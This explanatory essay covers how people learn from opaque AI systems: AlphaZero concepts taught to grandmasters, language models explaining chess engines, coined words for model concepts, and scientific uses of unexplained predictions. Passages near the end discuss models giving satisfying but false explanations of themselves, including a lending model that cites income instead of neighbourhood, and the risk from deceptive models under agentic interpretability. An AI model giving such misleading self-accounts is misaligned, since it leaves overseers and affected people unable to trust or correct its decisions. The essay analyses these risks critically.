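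The figure does show how selective the rest of the study was. Out of 1,000 candidates, only 24 would have passed.

The second filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues tried to rebuild each remaining vector from the main directions of activity in human games, h₁ to hₖ, and then from those in AlphaZero's games, a₁ to aₖ. The novelty score is the difference between the two errors:

novelty(v) = min ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖²,

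where the computer chooses the numbers βᵢ and γᵢ to make each error as small as possible. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the smaller error for every number of directions k that they tried. This removed another 27.1 per cent, which would leave about 17 of the original 1,000.

"Novel" has a narrow meaning here. The candidates came from AlphaZero's games, which probably favored those games in the comparison with human games. Human games also record only what people chose to play, and a grandmaster may know an idea well but avoid it because it seems too risky.

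### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One of the surviving concepts appears in a position just before White's ninth move. The grandmaster who saw the position moved a bishop to e3, which follows the basic principles of bringing pieces into play and controlling the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, to g5.

Black replies by pushing a pawn one square to h6, attacking the bishop. The bishop then retreats to e3, the square the grandmaster had chosen. Each side has used one extra move, so White has lost no time. The position is the one the grandmaster would have reached, with Black to move, except that Black's pawn is on h6.

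The pawn matters a few moves later. Black moves the king towards that side of the board for safety, and White then gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop. By the usual count, White loses nine points and gets six. But with the pawn on h6, Black's king is exposed, and White has the better position. According to Schut and colleagues, White would have a losing position without the pawn there.

Players already know that provoking a weakness can be useful, and they sometimes sacrifice a queen for an immediate attack. AlphaZero surprised the grandmasters by combining such ideas for a long-term advantage. In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king, which the grandmaster called "not natural". Schut and colleagues roughly describe what the two positions have in common, but admit that it isn't obvious.

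### The four grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each worked on a different set of three or four concepts over three phases, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In the first phase, they chose moves without help. In the second, they saw the same puzzles again with AlphaZero's lines of play. In the third, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. They never received a name or description of any concept. Each saw 36 to 48 puzzles, apparently counting repeats, so someone who saw 36 would have worked on 24 different positions.

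Answers counted as correct if they matched AlphaZero's:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues first reported the study in a 2023 preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, which gave only percentages. It listed the fourth grandmaster's final score as 44 per cent, which matches 7 out of 16. The published version gives the score as 7 out of 15 but still lists the gain as 6 percentage points, although its counts make the gain about 9.

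All four grandmasters improved, and their combined score rose from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, the chance of at least eight rises among the ten changes would be about 5 per cent.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (a measure of how much the average might vary by chance) of 0.12. That standard error seems too small. If scores rose on eight concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two, for a total gain of 11 puzzles, the ordinary formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The gain could still be about 2.7 times its standard error, so it may well be real, but it is much less certain than the published figure suggests.

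A real gain could still have causes other than learning the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have been easier. They assigned puzzles to the two phases at random, but with only four per concept in each phase, chance could easily have made one set harder. They add in the published version that the lessons may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves, though they think this is less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time.

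The puzzles were chosen by searching for positions in which a strong version of AlphaZero missed the best move. A player who noticed that the natural move was usually wrong could score better without learning any particular concept. A control group could have tested this by studying AlphaZero's moves in random positions and then taking the same final test. Schut and colleagues made that comparison with the student networks but not with people. World champions are scarce, but the study could have used a control that needed no extra players, such as testing each player on another player's concepts after the lessons.

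The scoring counted a strong move as wrong if it differed from AlphaZero's. The preprint describes cases of "overthinking", in which players mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. These players may have understood more than their scores indicate. But a player could also get full credit by matching AlphaZero's first move for a bad reason.

Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say a larger one is needed. No one appears to have published a replication. The prototypes are public, but AlphaZero's code, its games and the grandmasters' individual answers are not. Other researchers could try the method on Lc0, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design, and teach the concepts they find to a larger group of strong players.

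### What the grandmasters can now oversee

Before the lesson, the grandmaster who moved the bishop to e3 matched AlphaZero on none of the four puzzles for that concept. Afterwards, he matched it on two of four new ones. If the gain is real, he can now predict some moves that would once have surprised him. But after the lessons, the four players still disagreed with AlphaZero on more than half of the puzzles. So a player's disagreement with the program in a new position would be weak evidence that the program had made a mistake.

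Teaching by example could make some mistakes harder to catch. The players learned from AlphaZero's choices, which the study always treated as correct. If AlphaZero misjudged a type of position, a good student would learn the misjudgement and get a higher score for it. Chess games have results, so researchers could check for this by having players continue from the test positions against strong opponents and seeing whether those who chose AlphaZero's moves did better.

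It is harder to tell whether the grandmasters understood the concepts or learned to imitate AlphaZero. Michie and Hayes-Michie pointed out that experts can't put much of their skill into words and teach apprentices mainly through well-chosen examples. *Discovery as Collaboration* says the part of a person that has skills but can't explain them is like a zombie. Schut and colleagues also taught by example, so the grandmasters may have learned a skill that neither they nor the network can explain. If so, they could still give a useful second opinion, but couldn't tell anyone what it was based on.

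The grandmasters' comments suggest that they understood at least some of the moves. One gave proper chess reasons for the quiet queen move, saying that it stopped an enemy knight from reaching a good square, protected a pawn and prepared the later sacrifice. However, AlphaZero had already shown him the line, and as with move 37 in Go, a player who can explain a move afterwards may not be able to generalise from it. The higher scores on new puzzles are modest evidence that these players could generalise a little.

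The bishop puzzle suggests a better test. The queen sacrifice works with Black's pawn on h6 and loses without it. Researchers could show players pairs of similar-looking positions, with the crucial detail missing from one. Someone who had only learned that AlphaZero tends to play surprising sacrifices would give up the queen in both positions. Someone who understood the idea would keep the queen in the position without the pawn and could point out that the pawn was missing. The study's final puzzles were all examples of the concepts, so they couldn't distinguish these two kinds of player.

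A grandmaster who passed that test would understand the move in a way the chemistry students couldn't understand their rule. He could follow the line to its end and see how the pawn exposes the king. He also wouldn't have to ask whether the factor was fair, since both players have accepted the rules and want to win. A doctor who learned to recognise a machine's concept in X-rays would often be more like the students. She might apply it accurately to new patients without knowing what it corresponded to in the body, or whether it came from disease or from the scanner.

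Finding concepts may extend to much stronger systems more easily than teaching them. The search needs no human labels, and *Unsupervised methods for concept discovery in AlphaZero* relates it to the researcher Collin Burns's argument that label-free methods should scale to superhuman systems. But people still have to learn what the search finds. Schut and colleagues chose world champions because they expected the concepts to be just beyond what the best players knew. They suggest that players might learn more with unlimited time and a chance to try their own moves against AlphaZero. Roycroft studied an ending that a computer had solved completely and still mastered only part of it.

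## Putting a machine's reasons into words

The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had to learn from examples because nobody had a description of the concepts to give them. A description would have been easier to question and to pass on. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now write a confident-sounding explanation of almost any decision, their own or another program's, but it is hard to tell whether the explanation is accurate.

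An explanation is fluent if it reads well, and useful if it helps people do their task better. It is faithful only if it names the factors the system used. For example, a chess coach can explain an engine's move to a student with an excellent reason that had nothing to do with why the engine chose it.

The former world champion Viswanathan Anand has said that players can still disagree with chess engines but have lost the ability to explain why. In 2026, three research teams had language models explain the engines' moves. Chess suits these experiments because an engine can check whether the advice works.

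### Turning a plan into prose

Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, used the engine Stockfish to build a tree of moves for each short puzzle. The tree contained the best move at every turn and the opponent's three best replies. A language model then described the tree in a paragraph. To test the paragraph, they gave it to a player who had not seen the tree. At each of the opponent's turns, they tried three replies and continued with the one the player handled worst. Stockfish then estimated the player's chance of winning from the final position.

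On 100 puzzles, OpenAI's model o3 scored 0.622 without help and 0.851 with the raw tree, while perfect play would have scored 0.877. With a paragraph o3 had written from the tree, it scored 0.813. The names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork", didn't help o3, which scored 0.611 with them. They raised the score of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, from 0.195 to 0.320, but it scored 0.602 with the tree. Cui and colleagues tried 12 kinds of description on each model, and 19 of the 24 scores were lower than the same model's score with the raw tree.

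So the prose usually lost something, but it was also much shorter. When the researchers allowed six replies at each turn, some trees became too long for o3 to read at once.

Asking a model to improve its own description sometimes made it worse. In one version of the experiment, a model criticised and rewrote its text three times. This helped when o3 wrote the text, but when gpt-oss-120b wrote it, o3's score as the player fell from 0.795 to 0.678. In one puzzle, gpt-oss-120b's first draft correctly told Black to capture with the king and expect a good endgame. After three rounds of criticism, it recommended the same capture but added that Black's game was essentially lost, when Black was about to come out a rook ahead.

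The researchers also tested 30 university students on puzzles from a children's book of chess tactics. The book's solutions served as the human explanations, and o3 wrote the machine explanations. The table gives the students' and o3's average scores, first when the opponent always played the expected reply and then when the test looked for the player's worst response. The best possible score was 0.722.

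| Explanation | Students, expected replies | Students, worst of three | o3, expected replies | o3, worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.452 | 0.437 | 0.480 | 0.387 |
| Human | 0.573 | 0.531 | 0.646 | 0.588 |
| Machine | 0.604 | 0.513 | 0.722 | 0.619 |

Both kinds of text helped the students. In the harder test, the human text closed about a third of the gap between their unaided score and perfect play, and the machine text closed about a quarter. This difference is small compared with the spread in scores, about 0.12 on either side of each average. But o3 did better with the machine text in both tests, so a language model may be a poor substitute for a human reader when researchers test which explanation is better.

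One of the machine explanations recommended the right queen move but misidentified the captured knight as a pawn. A student who followed the advice would have played correctly but misunderstood what the move had won.

Cui and colleagues call a description faithful if a player can recover the engine's moves from it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this kind of faithfulness behavioural. The description need not reflect how Stockfish came to rate one position above another.

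### Ideas that carry over

A plan for one position may not help a player understand the next. Press and Golubev (2026), in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, tested whether the ideas in an explanation hold in new positions. They took 100 master-game positions in which one move kept an advantage and another lost it. Stockfish then played on from each move, producing a set of good positions and a set of bad ones.

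A language model looked at four positions from each set and wrote ideas that were true of the good ones and false of the bad ones. It wrote each idea as a short program that returns yes or no for any position. The researchers ran the programs on 24 new positions: eight good, eight bad and eight "nearby negatives", in which play began with the better move but went wrong later. An idea's score was its lowest accuracy across the three groups. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" might separate the good positions from the bad ones perfectly, but it would score zero if Black also had a pawn on d6 in all the nearby negatives.

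Most models did badly when the researchers simply asked them for general ideas. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, scored 3.1 per cent. One of its ideas, that White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5, matched all eight examples but explained nothing.

Press and Golubev's own method, BinProp, has the model look for ideas before it is given the position it must explain. Over 100 rounds, the model proposes ideas, and a program tests each one on 200,000 positions, half winning and half losing. One idea, "The player to move is ahead in material", was true of 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. The program keeps an idea if the gap between these two percentages is more than one point and the idea doesn't overlap too much with a better one. To explain a particular move, BinProp picks three of the kept ideas that fit the examples.

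With BinProp, Fable 5's score rose to 29.6 per cent, the highest of the eight models, and the average rose from 7.9 to 23.5 per cent. Both are still below the roughly 35 per cent that a program answering at random would average by getting about half of each group right. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, since a real idea tends to be right or wrong about a whole group of similar positions, and one bad group is enough to ruin its score. But it shows that the ideas are far from reliable. BinProp also improved all eight models' scores in Go and shogi (Japanese chess), but it lowered Fable 5's score in draughts from 35.5 to 24.1 per cent.

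Nineteen of Fable 5's 20 chess ideas combine several simpler ones. If certain conditions are met, one of them can be true because the player has a profitable capture, an enemy pawn is weak, a pawn is close to promotion, or the enemy king is under attack. Such a rule may generalise well, but a chess player is unlikely to consider it a single idea.

Fifteen titled players compared BinProp's explanations with those the same models had given when asked directly. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 choices, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, so they may have had no real preference. When two players judged the same pair, they agreed only 63 per cent of the time. The scores came from the programs, whereas the players judged prose that another language model had polished. A script had also checked simple claims in the prose, such as where the pieces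 stood.

Press and Golubev also scored explanations written in the style of Cui and colleagues. These got 2.4 per cent, slightly less than Fable 5 got when asked directly, although similar descriptions had clearly helped players in the earlier study. An explanation can help a player by giving an exact plan for one position, even if nothing in the plan applies to other positions.

Press and Golubev say that their score doesn't measure whether an explanation matches the engine's internal reasoning. For example, they used another Go program, KataGo, to play out AlphaGo's move 37 and three alternatives, and found three ideas in their collection that were true after move 37 but not after the alternatives. These may be good reasons to play the move, but nothing connects them to what happened inside AlphaGo.

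### An explainer attached to a chess network

*Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) connects a language model's explanations to a chess network's internal activity. Its system, QUEEN, joins a small language model to Leela, a network that plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead. Extra connections let the language model draw on Leela's activity, from its early to its late layers, while it writes. The researchers first trained these connections on questions with definite answers, such as which pieces would attack a square after a given series of moves.

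They then trained QUEEN on thousands of explanations by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and, over seven further rounds, on explanations built from its own analyses. In each round, QUEEN analysed the positions after its three most promising moves, and another language model merged the analyses into an explanation of the original position. The researchers discarded an explanation if Stockfish rated its recommended line of play worse than QUEEN's previous one.

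QUEEN's estimated rating rose from 1782 to 2697, close to the median of 2730 for grandmasters on the chess site Lichess. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 2071. QUEEN's prose did not improve as much. GPT-5.6 Sol, the only grader, gave it 4.45 out of 5 for fluency but 2.76 for using chess concepts correctly and without inventing things. It gave its own explanations 3.61 for concepts. A grader may well favour its own style, but Bhaskar and colleagues accept that QUEEN is weak on concepts. They suspect that invented patterns survive the merging step and pass from one round of training to the next.

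The researchers didn't test whether the prose matches the computation in either network, though two of their experiments come close. In one, they replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces on the board, and the score of an early version of QUEEN fell from 1782 to 514. This shows that QUEEN needs Leela to play well, but not that the reasons QUEEN gives come from Leela. A commentator can likewise rely on an expert's moves and make up the reasons for them.

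The other experiment used 1,000 positions with at least five moves of nearly equal value. QUEEN chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. Bhaskar and colleagues take this as a sign that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela's move and make up a reason for it. That seems right, but it also means that in more than half of these positions, QUEEN's explanation can't be an account of Leela's choice. And QUEEN might still be making up a reason for a move it chose in some other way.

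Researchers could test QUEEN's explanations more directly. Because QUEEN writes its prose before it names its move, they could change a claim in the prose and see whether the move changes too. They could also alter Leela's activity along a concept vector, such as one for king safety, and check whether QUEEN both plays differently and stops mentioning the king. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach for AI systems that describe the parts of other networks. Researchers often grade these descriptions against experts' descriptions, but the experts may have missed something, and in some cases the paper's own system was more accurate than the published account. The paper instead proposes testing whether parts of the network can replace one another as their descriptions imply.

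### New words for machine concepts

These chess studies all rely on words that players already have. If a network's concept has no human name, the nearest familiar word may mislead people. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim therefore propose coining new words for such concepts. One objection is that a long enough description in ordinary language would do the same job. Hewitt and colleagues reply that people could describe a house every time they mentioned one, but without the word would find it hard to talk about courthouses and houseboats.

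A language model turns every word it reads into a list of numbers. To add a word, the researchers add a new list, e, and use the word in requests such as "Give me a ___ answer." They pair each request x with a chosen reply y⁺, which shows the concept, and a rejected reply y⁻, which doesn't. Training then adjusts only the numbers in e:

minimise over e the average of L(x, y⁺, y⁻),

where L is a measure of error that falls as the model becomes more likely to write the chosen reply rather than the rejected one. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the new word.

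In two experiments, the researchers taught human concepts to Gemma, a small model from Google. One new word made it much better at keeping to a requested length. Another made its answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when guessing a number from 1 to 9, so it had only about a 20 per cent chance of finding a given number in 100 guesses, compared with 69 per cent for ten random guesses. With the new word, its guesses varied much more.

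A third experiment tried instead to convey a concept from the machine to people. Gemma wrote several replies to each request and scored them, and the researchers trained a word for "good" on the highest- and lowest-scoring replies. Gemma wrote an effusive tiramisu recipe when asked for one that was extremely "good" in this sense, but refused to give a recipe when asked for one that was extremely not "good". On average, it rated the "good" replies 3.8 out of 5 and the not "good" replies 3.2, a small gap. People still had to read the replies to work out what the word meant.

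In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words for seven simple concepts, such as flattery and short answers, then asked the model, Gemma, to define them. Gemma had seen only examples, but it could often describe what it had learned. When defining a word trained on wrong answers, it wrote that the answers this word called for showed "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt".

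To check a definition, the researchers put it into a request in place of the word and measured how far Gemma's replies moved from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. The words moved the replies 92 per cent of the way on average. The definitions, which a stronger model had compiled from Gemma's answers to 12 questions, moved them 83 per cent of the way. The worst result was 32 per cent, for a word that made Gemma overuse "like".

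A definition can pass this test without being a good description. The one for the wrong-answer word was an instruction to be confused or unhelpful, or to reply with a random word or a string of characters. It scored 127 per cent, meaning the replies were even more wrong than the training examples. But a reader might never guess from it that the word stood for incorrect answers.

Hewitt and colleagues trained a new word on one-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, it offered "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's replies from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also cut the median reply from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. Like the minus nine for depression, "lack" has a measurable effect that no one can explain.

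The researchers had chosen the examples for these words, so they knew what each word was supposed to mean. They came closer to a machine-only concept with a word for replies to which a Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to an ordinary reply. Gemma produced such replies 67 per cent of the time with the word, compared with 28 per cent with only five examples in the request. A person could use this word to get the replies without being able to say what they had in common. Later work has also concentrated on control. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) treats new words as a substitute for retraining that trains fewer parameters. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), researchers train a word for an unwanted trait, show it to the model during further training, and remove it before releasing the model.

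### The model as a teacher

Someone who doesn't understand a definition can ask about it. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* builds on this by proposing "agentic interpretability", in which a model explains itself over a long conversation, works out what the learner knows and where they are confused, and offers help without waiting for the right question. Kim and her co-authors contrast this with "inspective" methods, which study a network's internals without its help.

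The paper describes a hypothetical chess program that could talk, but reports no experiment with one. The program might notice that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow manoeuvring, introduce a new concept under an invented name, and write puzzles just beyond the player's current ability. The four grandmasters, by contrast, all learned from fixed puzzles and lines of play.

To test the learner, the researchers would write the concept as a function f of an input x, and perhaps of the model's output y. They would then count how often the learner's guesses about new cases match f. If they can't calculate f, they can measure something the concept should help with, such as the player's rating. Michie's ultra-strong criterion also judges a machine by how well its students perform.

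Conversations are hard to compare because every learner asks different things and a model may answer the same question in different ways. Kim and her co-authors suggest using language models in place of learners during development, to save time and money. The chess results are a reason for caution, since o3 preferred the machine explanations in the same test where the students did slightly better with the human ones.

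### Explanations that satisfy

A good teacher has to know what a particular student will find convincing. A model with that skill could also give explanations that are satisfying but false, even without intending to deceive. If developers trained it on learners' ratings, and learners gave high ratings to explanations that felt clear, training would favour such explanations whether or not they were true.

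The chess studies didn't measure how often this happens, but they suggest that approval is a weak guide. Titled players often disagreed about which explanation was better. When gpt-oss-120b rewrote its descriptions to answer a critic's objections, many became less useful to the player. The critic was the same model, so the result may not carry over to human critics.

An honest model could also be wrong about itself. Kim and her co-authors say that models have little understanding of why they behave as they do, much as native speakers produce grammatical sentences without being able to state the rules. They accept that their approach depends on a cooperative model and may miss important behaviour in a deceptive one. They think inspective methods may be better for high-stakes safety work. They also suggest combining the two approaches by questioning a model while researchers alter its internal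 activity, so that its account has to fit what they can see.

Testing learners on new cases offers some protection, because a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions, but how much depends on the cases. Suppose a lender's model approves applicants according to their neighbourhood, but the explanation it generates for a trainee is based on income. Among 100 ordinary applicants, the two factors might lead to the same decision for 90. The trainee would then predict those 90 decisions correctly and believe she understood the model. If the test used only applicants for whom the factors disagreed, she would get every one wrong. So someone other than the model should choose the cases and look for ones where rival explanations lead to different predictions.

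The correct answers also have to come from somewhere other than the model's own account. One concept Kim and her co-authors mention is whether the model would say a reply is good. A learner can become very good at predicting what a model says without learning what affects its decisions. In the lending example, the researchers should compare the trainee's guesses with the model's actual approvals, or change an applicant's neighbourhood and see whether the decision changes.

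The false story about income is nearly good enough for predicting ordinary decisions. It does more damage when the trainee has to judge whether the model is fair, because income is a familiar reason to refuse a loan and she would probably see nothing wrong. An applicant who heard the same story might spend months trying to earn more, even though the decision depended on her address.

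## How scientists use predictions they cannot explain

The false story about income did harm because the trainee and the applicant relied on it without testing it. Scientists also get doubtful suggestions from models, but they can usually test them before anyone relies on them.

Philosophers of science separate the context of discovery, how someone arrived at an idea, from the context of justification, why anyone should believe it. It doesn't matter if a chemist got an idea from a dream, as long as experiments later support it. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (Duede, 2022) applies this distinction to neural networks. Nobody can check the reasoning behind a network's output, which matters if researchers present that output as a finding. But this does little harm if they use the output only to decide where to look, because the finding will then rest on other evidence.

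One of Duede's examples is a 2018 study of earthquake aftershocks. Given one place that had an aftershock and one that didn't, the best existing theory rated the place with the aftershock as more likely only about 58 per cent of the time. A neural network did so 85 per cent of the time. The researchers couldn't read its reasoning, so they compared its maps of likely aftershocks with maps of known physical quantities. Three quantities that geophysicists hadn't considered relevant, including the maximum change in shear stress, explained nearly all the variation in the network's predictions. None of the three was among the network's inputs or outputs. Geophysicists can calculate them for a new earthquake and compare them with where the aftershocks strike, without understanding how the network works.

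Researchers still need a reason to follow one lead over another, since each takes time and money. Duede thinks a network's accuracy on new data is a good enough reason to follow a lead, but not to accept a result.

### Evidence that connects a model to the world

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, agrees that opacity gets too much of the blame. She argues that a model can itself help people understand the world only if there is evidence connecting what the model picks up to what produces the outcome. She calls a lack of such evidence "link uncertainty".

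She starts with a model that anyone can follow. The economist Thomas Schelling put two kinds of coins on a board and moved any coin that had more than 70 per cent of the other kind among its neighbours. After enough moves, the board was segregated, even though no coin had to move just because it was in the minority. The model shows how mild individual preferences could segregate a city, but not that they did so in any actual city, and studying every move of every coin wouldn't help anyone find out. Many years later, research on real residents' preferences gave the idea limited support.

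Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how a mole's appearance relates to cancer, so she thinks the network can add to their understanding, at least for the mostly white patients in its training data.

Another, called Deep Patient, predicts dozens of illnesses from medical records. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy to predict. Its developers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little about a patient. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests rather than the illnesses. The asthma rule had a similar flaw.

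The third network predicted from dating-site photographs whether people were gay or straight. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified the gay man 91 per cent of the time. For women, its accuracy was 83 per cent. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones in the womb influence both sexual orientation and the shape of the face. But they noted that the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth. Even a complete account of the network's arithmetic wouldn't show whether the theory is correct.

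Sullivan's argument requires some knowledge of the network. She suggests using saliency maps to tell whether it relies on moles or on something irrelevant in the picture, but Kim's test with scrambled weights showed that some of these maps hardly depend on what a network has learned. Opacity may therefore be a bigger obstacle than she allows, because people who misidentify the factor a network relies on can't look for evidence about it.

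Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects that Sullivan overstates how much such models explain. Jensen argues that even when a model is firmly grounded in data, people may still not know what causes the pattern it found, and calls this ignorance "mechanism uncertainty". The hospital index's weight for depression is a good example.

For oversight, the main difference between Duede and Sullivan is whether people keep using the model. In Duede's examples, scientists can discard the network once they have a hypothesis to test. A hospital or a lender keeps using its model, so it needs the evidence about the model itself that Sullivan asks for.

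### From a network to a theorem

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, like a tangled string with its ends joined. Mathematicians describe knots by invariants, quantities that stay the same however someone bends the loop. Geometric invariants come from the shape of the space around the knot. Algebraic invariants include the signature, a whole number. The research in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI* began with a guess that the two kinds were related in a way nobody had noticed.

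The researchers assembled a large set of knots and trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants. According to Duede, the network was right about 78 per cent of the time on knots it hadn't seen, compared with 25 per cent by chance. So the signature and the geometric invariants were probably connected, but the network's weights didn't show how.

They then used attribution, which estimates how much each input matters to a network's answers. For each geometric invariant xᵢ, they calculated

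rᵢ = the average over all knots of |∂L/∂xᵢ|,

where L is the network's error. A large rᵢ means that a small change in that invariant changes the error a lot. Three numbers stood out. To picture them, imagine a tube around the knot whose surface unrolls into a flat parallelogram. One side, λ, runs along the knot, and its length is the first number. The other side, μ, runs around the tube, and since it is a complex number, its real and imaginary parts supply the other two.

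Attribution didn't show how the three fit together. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The Signature and Cusp Geometry of Hyperbolic Knots*, plotted the signature against the real part of μ, coloured the points by λ, and came up with a new quantity that they named the natural slope:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ × Re(μ) / |μ|².

The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from having right angles. For a knot that mathematicians label 12a52, λ is 27.7228 and μ is −1.2838 + 0.5145i, so the slope is about −18.6. The knot's signature is −8, and twice that is −16. For a simpler knot, the stevedore, the slope is about 1.8 and the signature is 0. The slope seems to stay near twice the signature without equaling it.

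It was natural to guess that the gap is never more than some constant times the volume of the space around the knot. That turned out to be false. By twisting three strands of a knot more and more, the mathematicians produced examples in which the gap outgrows any such limit. They then proved a corrected version:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c × vol(K) × inj(K)⁻³.

Here σ(K) is the signature, vol(K) is the volume and c is a constant. The last term, inj(K), is small when the space around the knot contains very short loops, so the theorem allows a larger gap for such knots.

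The proof also gives a reason for the connection. It constructs a surface that has the knot as its edge and twists along that edge by the even number nearest to the slope. An older theorem shows how to calculate the signature from any surface with that edge. The proof doesn't use the network, so it would be valid even if the network's predictions had been lucky guesses.

DeepMind (2021), the company behind the project, credits attribution with guiding the mathematician Marc Lackenby to the natural slope, and says no existing theory had suggested the link. Still, the network's role was modest. From it, the mathematicians learned that a search was worthwhile and which quantities they could probably ignore. Duede notes that they could have found the same three numbers by trying different sets of inputs to see which predicted best. Either method works only because mathematicians had already defined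 every input.

### Naming what a network finds in a face

In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) studied what influences American judges when they decide, within a day or two of an arrest, whether a defendant waits for trial in jail or at home. By law, the decision should depend on the risk that the defendant will flee or be arrested again. The researchers' network took pixels as input, so they would have learned nothing from a list of the most important inputs.

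Their data covered 51,751 arrests in one county in North Carolina. A model with the charge, the criminal record, some basic facts about the defendant and the police photograph ranked a jailed defendant above a released one 78.0 per cent of the time. A network with only the photograph did so 62.5 per cent of the time. Guessing would do so 50 per cent of the time, so the photograph alone was enough for 12.5 of the 28 points by which the full model beat chance, or about 45 per cent. By another common measure, its share was 27 per cent. Judges jailed the quarter of defendants whom the photograph-only network scored highest 20.4 percentage points more often than the quarter it scored lowest. The difference in jailing rates between violent and non-violent charges was only 4.8 points.

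The network predicted how judges behave, not how defendants do. It also detected more than researchers already knew about. Sex, age, race, skin tone, four traits from psychology such as how trustworthy a face looks, and ordinary people's guesses about the judges' decisions together explained only 22.3 per cent of the variation in its scores.

To find out what else it used, the researchers had a second program generate artificial faces and alter each one gradually to raise or lower the network's score. In one pair, the predicted chance of jail went from 13 to 41 per cent. These pairs differed mostly in whatever affected the score, whereas two real photographs also differ in many irrelevant ways. Because the researchers might have read their own ideas into the pairs, they recruited 54 people online to examine them instead. Each person saw 50 pairs and guessed which face had the higher score,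 with feedback and a small reward for right answers.

These people started at little better than chance and reached 67 per cent after 30 pairs. People who practised on real photographs stayed at about 51 per cent, so the first group had learned something from the altered faces that people didn't learn from the raw data, as Michie's ultra-strong criterion requires. When the researchers asked what the difference was, nearly 40 per cent described how well-groomed the person looked. A separate group of 343 people then rated the real photographs for grooming, and the better-groomed defendants tended to get lower scores.

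To look for a second feature, the researchers trained a new network on pairs of equally well-groomed defendants, one jailed and one released, and repeated the procedure. The most useful descriptions were of a wide, round or puffy face, which they called "heavy-faced". Judges jailed the most heavy-faced quarter of defendants about 7 percentage points less often than the least heavy-faced quarter, and the best-groomed quarter 5.5 percentage points less often than the worst-groomed.

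Several checks support these findings. The researchers set aside 19,009 cases and didn't touch them until the journal had accepted the article, and the main results held up in those cases. They also gave volunteers criminal records with randomly altered photographs and asked them to decide, as a judge would, whom to jail. The volunteers were more likely to choose jail when the face in the photograph was less well-groomed or less heavy, which suggests that these features can affect decisions, though not that they affected real judges. When 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society were asked what influences judges, none mentioned any aspect of appearance except race.

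However, the two new features and all the known ones together explain only 27 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, so most of what the network uses is still unnamed. Repeating the procedure might yield more features, but Ludwig and Mullainathan say it can't produce an entirely new concept, because people have to recognise a difference before they can name it.

Naming the feature doesn't explain why a wide face should help a defendant, but it gives researchers an idea they can test elsewhere, which a network's score alone does not. Ludwig and Mullainathan use skin colour as an example. Someone who knows that it affects judges can ask whether it also affects the police, and whether it does so less at night, when it is harder to see.

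Some medical research has stopped before anyone named what the model had detected. Ludwig and Mullainathan cite a network that predicts patients' pain from knee X-rays better than doctors can. It apparently detects damage that medicine doesn't yet understand, but the researchers couldn't isolate what the damage was. Another team altered heartbeat recordings much as the mugshot study altered faces, but didn't produce hypotheses that people could understand. To get a usable marker from either study, someone would have to describe the difference, measure it in new patients, and check that it goes with the illness in them too.

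### Detectors that work before anyone knows why

In designs for gravitational-wave detectors, by contrast, anyone can see the position of every part. Gravitational waves are faint ripples in space from events such as collisions between black holes. The American observatory LIGO detects them by sending laser light along two four-kilometre arms and comparing the light that returns. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) used a program to search for better layouts of the lasers and mirrors. It wasn't obvious why some of the layouts the program found worked.

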